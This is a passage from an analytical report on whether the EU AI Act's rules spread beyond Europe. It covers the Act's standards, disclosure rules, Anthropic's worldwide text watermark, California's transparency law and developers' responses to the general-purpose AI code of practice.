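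Voluntary pledges are also limited evidence that companies apply the rules outside Europe. More than 230 companies have signed up to the AI Pact, an EU scheme for early compliance, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The pledges include mapping a company's AI systems and ensuring human oversight. They are evidence of preparation for the European market, but the portal's description includes no commitment to do the same elsewhere. Someone looking for a de facto effect would have to compare the logs and human-review tools that customers of the same product get inside and outside the EU.

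### Who is writing the standards?

Engler's claim that the EU would not set the detailed product rules alone (claim 3) is easier to examine now, because the standards containing those rules have to be written before companies can use them. The Act's requirements are general, so the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into technical specifications in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A company that follows a standard the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Most manufacturers will therefore have good reason to use the standards.

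Work on the standards is well behind schedule. A presentation published by the Council of the EU shows an original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the usual formal vote if the consultation on it went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

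EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers quality management, the procedures and responsibilities by which an organisation controls how it develops and maintains AI. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

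Other important standards were much less advanced. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*) went out for comment only in May 2026. A standards catalogue listed January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, but it had listed the same date for EN 18286, which appeared about six months earlier than that.

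Engler expected international standards bodies to have a large influence on this work, and the formal arrangements support that expectation. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* on the standards that it prefers international standards where they fit the Act. CEN also has agreements with international bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, that allow it to refer to their standards or adopt them whole.

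But the EU developed EN 18286 itself, although an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023. The Commission decided that the international standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a new one. Smith calls the result "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Smith also mentions another draft, developed with ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, that was close to a ballot, so the full set will probably include both home-grown standards and ones developed with international bodies.

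There is less evidence on the influence of foreign companies and governments. Experts join the European committee through national standards bodies, so people from foreign firms' European subsidiaries can presumably take part. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the text. The Commission's account does not break down the experts by employer or identify clauses that a foreign company or government changed. The faster procedure may also have reduced the influence of latecomers, because when a draft skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with comments from the consultation only in the next version.

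Engler was right that the EU would not work in isolation from international standards. His stronger claim, that exporters and their governments would help shape the rules, is plausible but unproven. The EU set aside an available international standard on quality management because it did not fit the law, which suggests that Europe has kept more control than Engler's account implied. But one standard is limited evidence, and this one applies to AI in every sector. Exporters of medical devices or robots might care more about standards specific to their products.

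BSI, the UK's national standards body, published EN 18286 as a British standard on 23 July 2026, according to its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). But BSI belongs to CEN, whose members agree to adopt European standards as national ones, so the publication is little evidence of demand from British companies.

According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing management system to the Act's obligations instead of starting again. This makes compliance cheaper, but it could also make it cheaper to treat the EU separately, by following the international standard everywhere and adding the European requirements only for systems sold in the EU.

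### LinkedIn, Uber and hiring software

For AI in human services, the most useful evidence would be a company's documented decision either to run one version of a high-risk system worldwide or to build a separate one for the EU. The Foundation's published results include no such decision by LinkedIn, Uber or any vendor of hiring software. The results are totals by sector and country, so they would not show how LinkedIn recommends candidates in Brazil, even if its parent, Microsoft, is among the companies citing the Act.

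This silence is not evidence for Engler's prediction of selective compliance (claim 5). A hiring-software vendor that does nothing to comply, inside or outside the EU, has not yet had to choose between complying only in the EU and complying everywhere.

Companies' responses to earlier EU laws give mixed evidence. According to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, the GDPR spread beyond Europe, but some American companies responded to later laws, such as the Digital Services Act for online platforms, by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe. The article predicts that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did because running several systems of AI governance would be complex and legally risky. Engler reasons similarly about LinkedIn, but the response to the later laws shows that global platforms can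 separate their European users when they dislike a rule enough.

The Omnibus has made enforcement against such platforms more centralised. It extends the supervision of the Commission's AI Office to AI systems built into very large online platforms, a legal category that includes LinkedIn. Companies may find a single European regulator harder to ignore than many national ones, which should strengthen compliance in the EU. But the change gives the AI Office no power over how LinkedIn treats users elsewhere.

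Uber's choices may become easier to study once the rules apply. In a footnote to his Brookings report, Engler wrote that ride-hailing companies would have to register many of their algorithms, including those that match drivers with customers and set drivers' pay, in a public EU database. He called the required documentation "paltry" but thought it might reveal systems unknown to the public. The entries would give researchers a list of algorithms that Uber uses in Europe, but researchers would still have to find out whether the company runs the same ones, with the same safeguards, elsewhere.

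## Have the disclosure rules and the rules for general-purpose models spread?

At least one of the AI Act's disclosure rules has spread beyond Europe. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, now adds an invisible watermark to Claude's text worldwide and cites the Act as the reason. There is much less evidence about chatbot notices, the subject of Engler's forecast. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have affected what developers publish, but some of the safety practices behind those publications are older than the rules.

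### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, the disclosure rules in Article 50 have required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Publishers must also label deepfakes and some AI-generated text, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a way that software can read, even if people cannot see it. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, new systems had to comply from 2 August and systems already on the market by 2 December. Engler's 2022 report discussed notices for people and did not mention machine-readable marks.

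### Chatbot notices

Engler expected most websites with chatbots to show a notice to every visitor. In Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Amy Worley of the consultancy Berkeley Research Group says that the Act's transparency notices have already spread, but the article gives no figures and doesn't name any chatbot that shows one outside Europe.

A proper test would involve opening the same chatbots from inside and outside the EU, before and after 2 August, and counting the AI disclosure notices. Nobody appears to have published such a test in the four months since the rule took effect. The count would also have to allow for chatbots that are obviously AI, because the rule doesn't require them to show a notice.

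Even a clear increase in disclosure outside Europe would not prove that the EU caused it. South Korea can fine companies that fail to tell users about AI, China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and some US states have their own disclosure laws. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), a study of image generators, describes labelling as a growing legal requirement "in many jurisdictions". A company operating in several jurisdictions may find it easiest to write one notice for everybody.

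Engler's suggestion that apps made for particular countries might carry the notice only in Europe is also untested. He made no such exception in his shorter article for Brookings, where he expected the rule to affect chatbots in phone apps "around the world".

### Claude's watermark

A language model often has a choice between words that would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. Normally the choice is random. With the watermark, it depends on a secret key and the preceding few words, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. The method works poorly on short passages and on text where only one word would be correct.

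Anthropic writes that it is adding the watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act". It applies the watermark globally "because we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". This is very direct evidence of a de facto effect, because the company follows an EU rule outside the EU and explains why. In Siegmann and Anderljung's formula, D, the cost of maintaining two products, is high because Anthropic cannot easily separate the two markets. V(eu), the extra cost of compliance on sales elsewhere, is close to zero, since Anthropic reports that the watermark has a negligible effect on speed and does not raise the model's price.

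The effect may not last, because Anthropic is still evaluating other approaches and would have a commercial reason to limit the watermark to Europe if enough customers elsewhere disliked it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that uses Claude only to translate or tidy up a press release and ends up with an AI signature on it.

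The Act covers AI output used in the EU even when the provider is based elsewhere, which could partly explain why Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. A report that Claude writes for a client in Texas may be read in Dublin, and Anthropic cannot know this in advance, so marking everything would be a safe way to obey the law. However, Anthropic does not give this as its reason, and the watermark also covers text used only in Brazil.

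Anthropic also watermarks text that its customers generate. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies to text from supported models on the company's own apps and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has also added it to older models such as Claude Opus 4.5, although some settings make it unreliable on those models. If a Brazilian shop builds a customer-service app on one of these models, the app's text will usually carry the watermark, even if the shop doesn't know about the AI Act. Engler's distinction between websites and local apps therefore makes little difference to this rule.

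Siegmann and Anderljung came closer to predicting this mechanism. They suggested in 2022 that developers of general-purpose models, also called foundation models, might want products built on those models to meet some EU requirements by default. But they doubted that labels for AI-generated content would spread.

The watermark has spread more widely than the ability to detect it. Anthropic offers its text detector to selected organisations, including regulators, news media and researchers. Its examples include civil society groups from the EU but none from elsewhere.

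### Other developers and the California law

Anthropic's explanation may not apply to other companies. OpenAI marks mainly images and audio, using signed metadata and Google's SynthID watermark. Its *EU AI Act: OpenAI Resources and Customer Guidance* does not state whether these marks differ by region.

Google's marks on AI-generated content are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because the company developed a watermark before it was required to use one. Its researchers described the text version of the watermark, SynthID, in 2024, after testing it on part of the traffic to Gemini, Google's chatbot. When Google signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented the decision as consistent with work already under way. She also warned that too many overlapping labels could confuse people. The Act may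 still make it harder for Google to abandon its marks.

A second possible cause is California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. California had postponed it from 1 January, after the EU had already set its own date. The shared date looks deliberate, but it does not prove that legislators wanted to match the EU. If they did, the AI Act influenced the Californian law's timing, which is a much smaller effect than supplying its content.

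The overlap makes it hard to say which law caused a company to mark its images or videos. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggests that Claude's text watermark might also serve to comply with the "very similar" Californian law. But California requires marking only for images, video and audio, so the EU law is much more likely to be the cause of the text watermark.

Companies complied unevenly with both laws at first. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers of generative AI, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool for detecting their own output. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. Some of these companies may have marked their content without offering a way to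 check it, so the audit is weaker evidence about marking than about detection tools.

### The rules for general-purpose models

Engler's June 2022 forecast did not cover general-purpose models. The EU added the AI Act's section on them after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, although member states had already proposed some rules that autumn. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers to document their models, publish a summary of the training data, follow EU copyright law and give information to companies that build on the models.

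The Act imposes stricter safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, cites an estimate that 12 developers have probably crossed this threshold, including seven American and one European. Nagrath writes for a US think tank that is critical of the Act, and objects that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Nearly all of these developers are foreign, which is also why the EU can influence AI development abroad at all.

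Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Those that do not sign it must show compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories.

Meta refused to sign the general-purpose code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta later signed the separate code on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the general-purpose code. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*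 (2025). xAI is not listed as a signatory of the content code.

DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese developers also have not signed the code for general-purpose models. They have few European users to lose, as Nagrath puts the Chinese share of chatbot traffic in Europe at 0.03%. This fits the theory behind the Brussels effect, which depends on companies wanting to keep their European customers.

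### Engler's objections

Engler opposed regulating general-purpose models as a class. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's November 2022 debate, he called the member states' proposal "deeply confused" because it lacked a real definition of the models and abandoned the principle of regulating AI by the risk of its use.

Engler (2022) set out the argument more fully the next day in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. A developer can improve a language model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and fair when other companies use it to grade essays or search legal documents. The rules would also burden models that people use only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

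Engler instead proposed requiring developers to give the model itself, with documentation, to any company that used it for a high-risk purpose such as hiring. That company could then test the model thoroughly and take full legal responsibility for it. OpenAI and others sold access through an online interface, so customers did not have the model itself and extensive testing was expensive. Engler admitted that his plan would not reduce deepfakes or hate speech, and would probably make both slightly worse by putting more copies of the models into circulation.

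The final Act includes a small part of this plan by requiring developers to give information to the companies that build on their models. But it also regulates the models directly, which probably gives the EU more influence abroad than Engler's approach would have. Companies that apply a model to a particular task are often local, but many of them use models from the same few developers, so a change by one developer can affect products in many countries.

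Anderljung argued in the debate that a de facto effect was "potentially likely" for foundation models. But a second version is expensive if the model must be retrained, and most of the duties that the EU adopted do not require retraining. A developer could, for example, prepare documentation only for the models it sold in Europe.

### Do developers follow the code everywhere?

Some of what developers do under the Act reaches the rest of the world automatically. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data online, citing the Act as the reason, and readers in any country can use them. Safety testing is also hard to confine to Europe if a company releases the same model everywhere. A developer's treatment of a powerful model that it never offered in the EU would be better evidence of the Act's influence abroad, but OpenAI does not address that case in its guidance.

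OpenAI's safety framework shows how hard it is to tell whether EU rules caused what a company does. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements", including the EU code. But this document builds on the company's Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI had already described how it evaluates and manages serious risks. California has also required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans since January 2026. The EU may have influenced the wording and detail of OpenAI's framework without being the reason the company has one.

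xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. If companies mostly agree to measures that they already take or find useful, counting signatures overstates how much the EU has changed their behaviour.

A dispute over "marginal-risk" clauses could provide better evidence. These clauses, which companies have discussed, would let a developer consider releasing an unsafe model if its rivals had begun to do so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the EU's AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence and safeguards. If a developer tightened its worldwide framework in response, the EU's influence would be much easier to identify.

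Companies can also avoid EU rules by keeping products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, during a dispute over whether privacy law allowed it to train AI on Europeans' data. Both decisions came about a year before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, so neither is good evidence of how developers respond to those rules.
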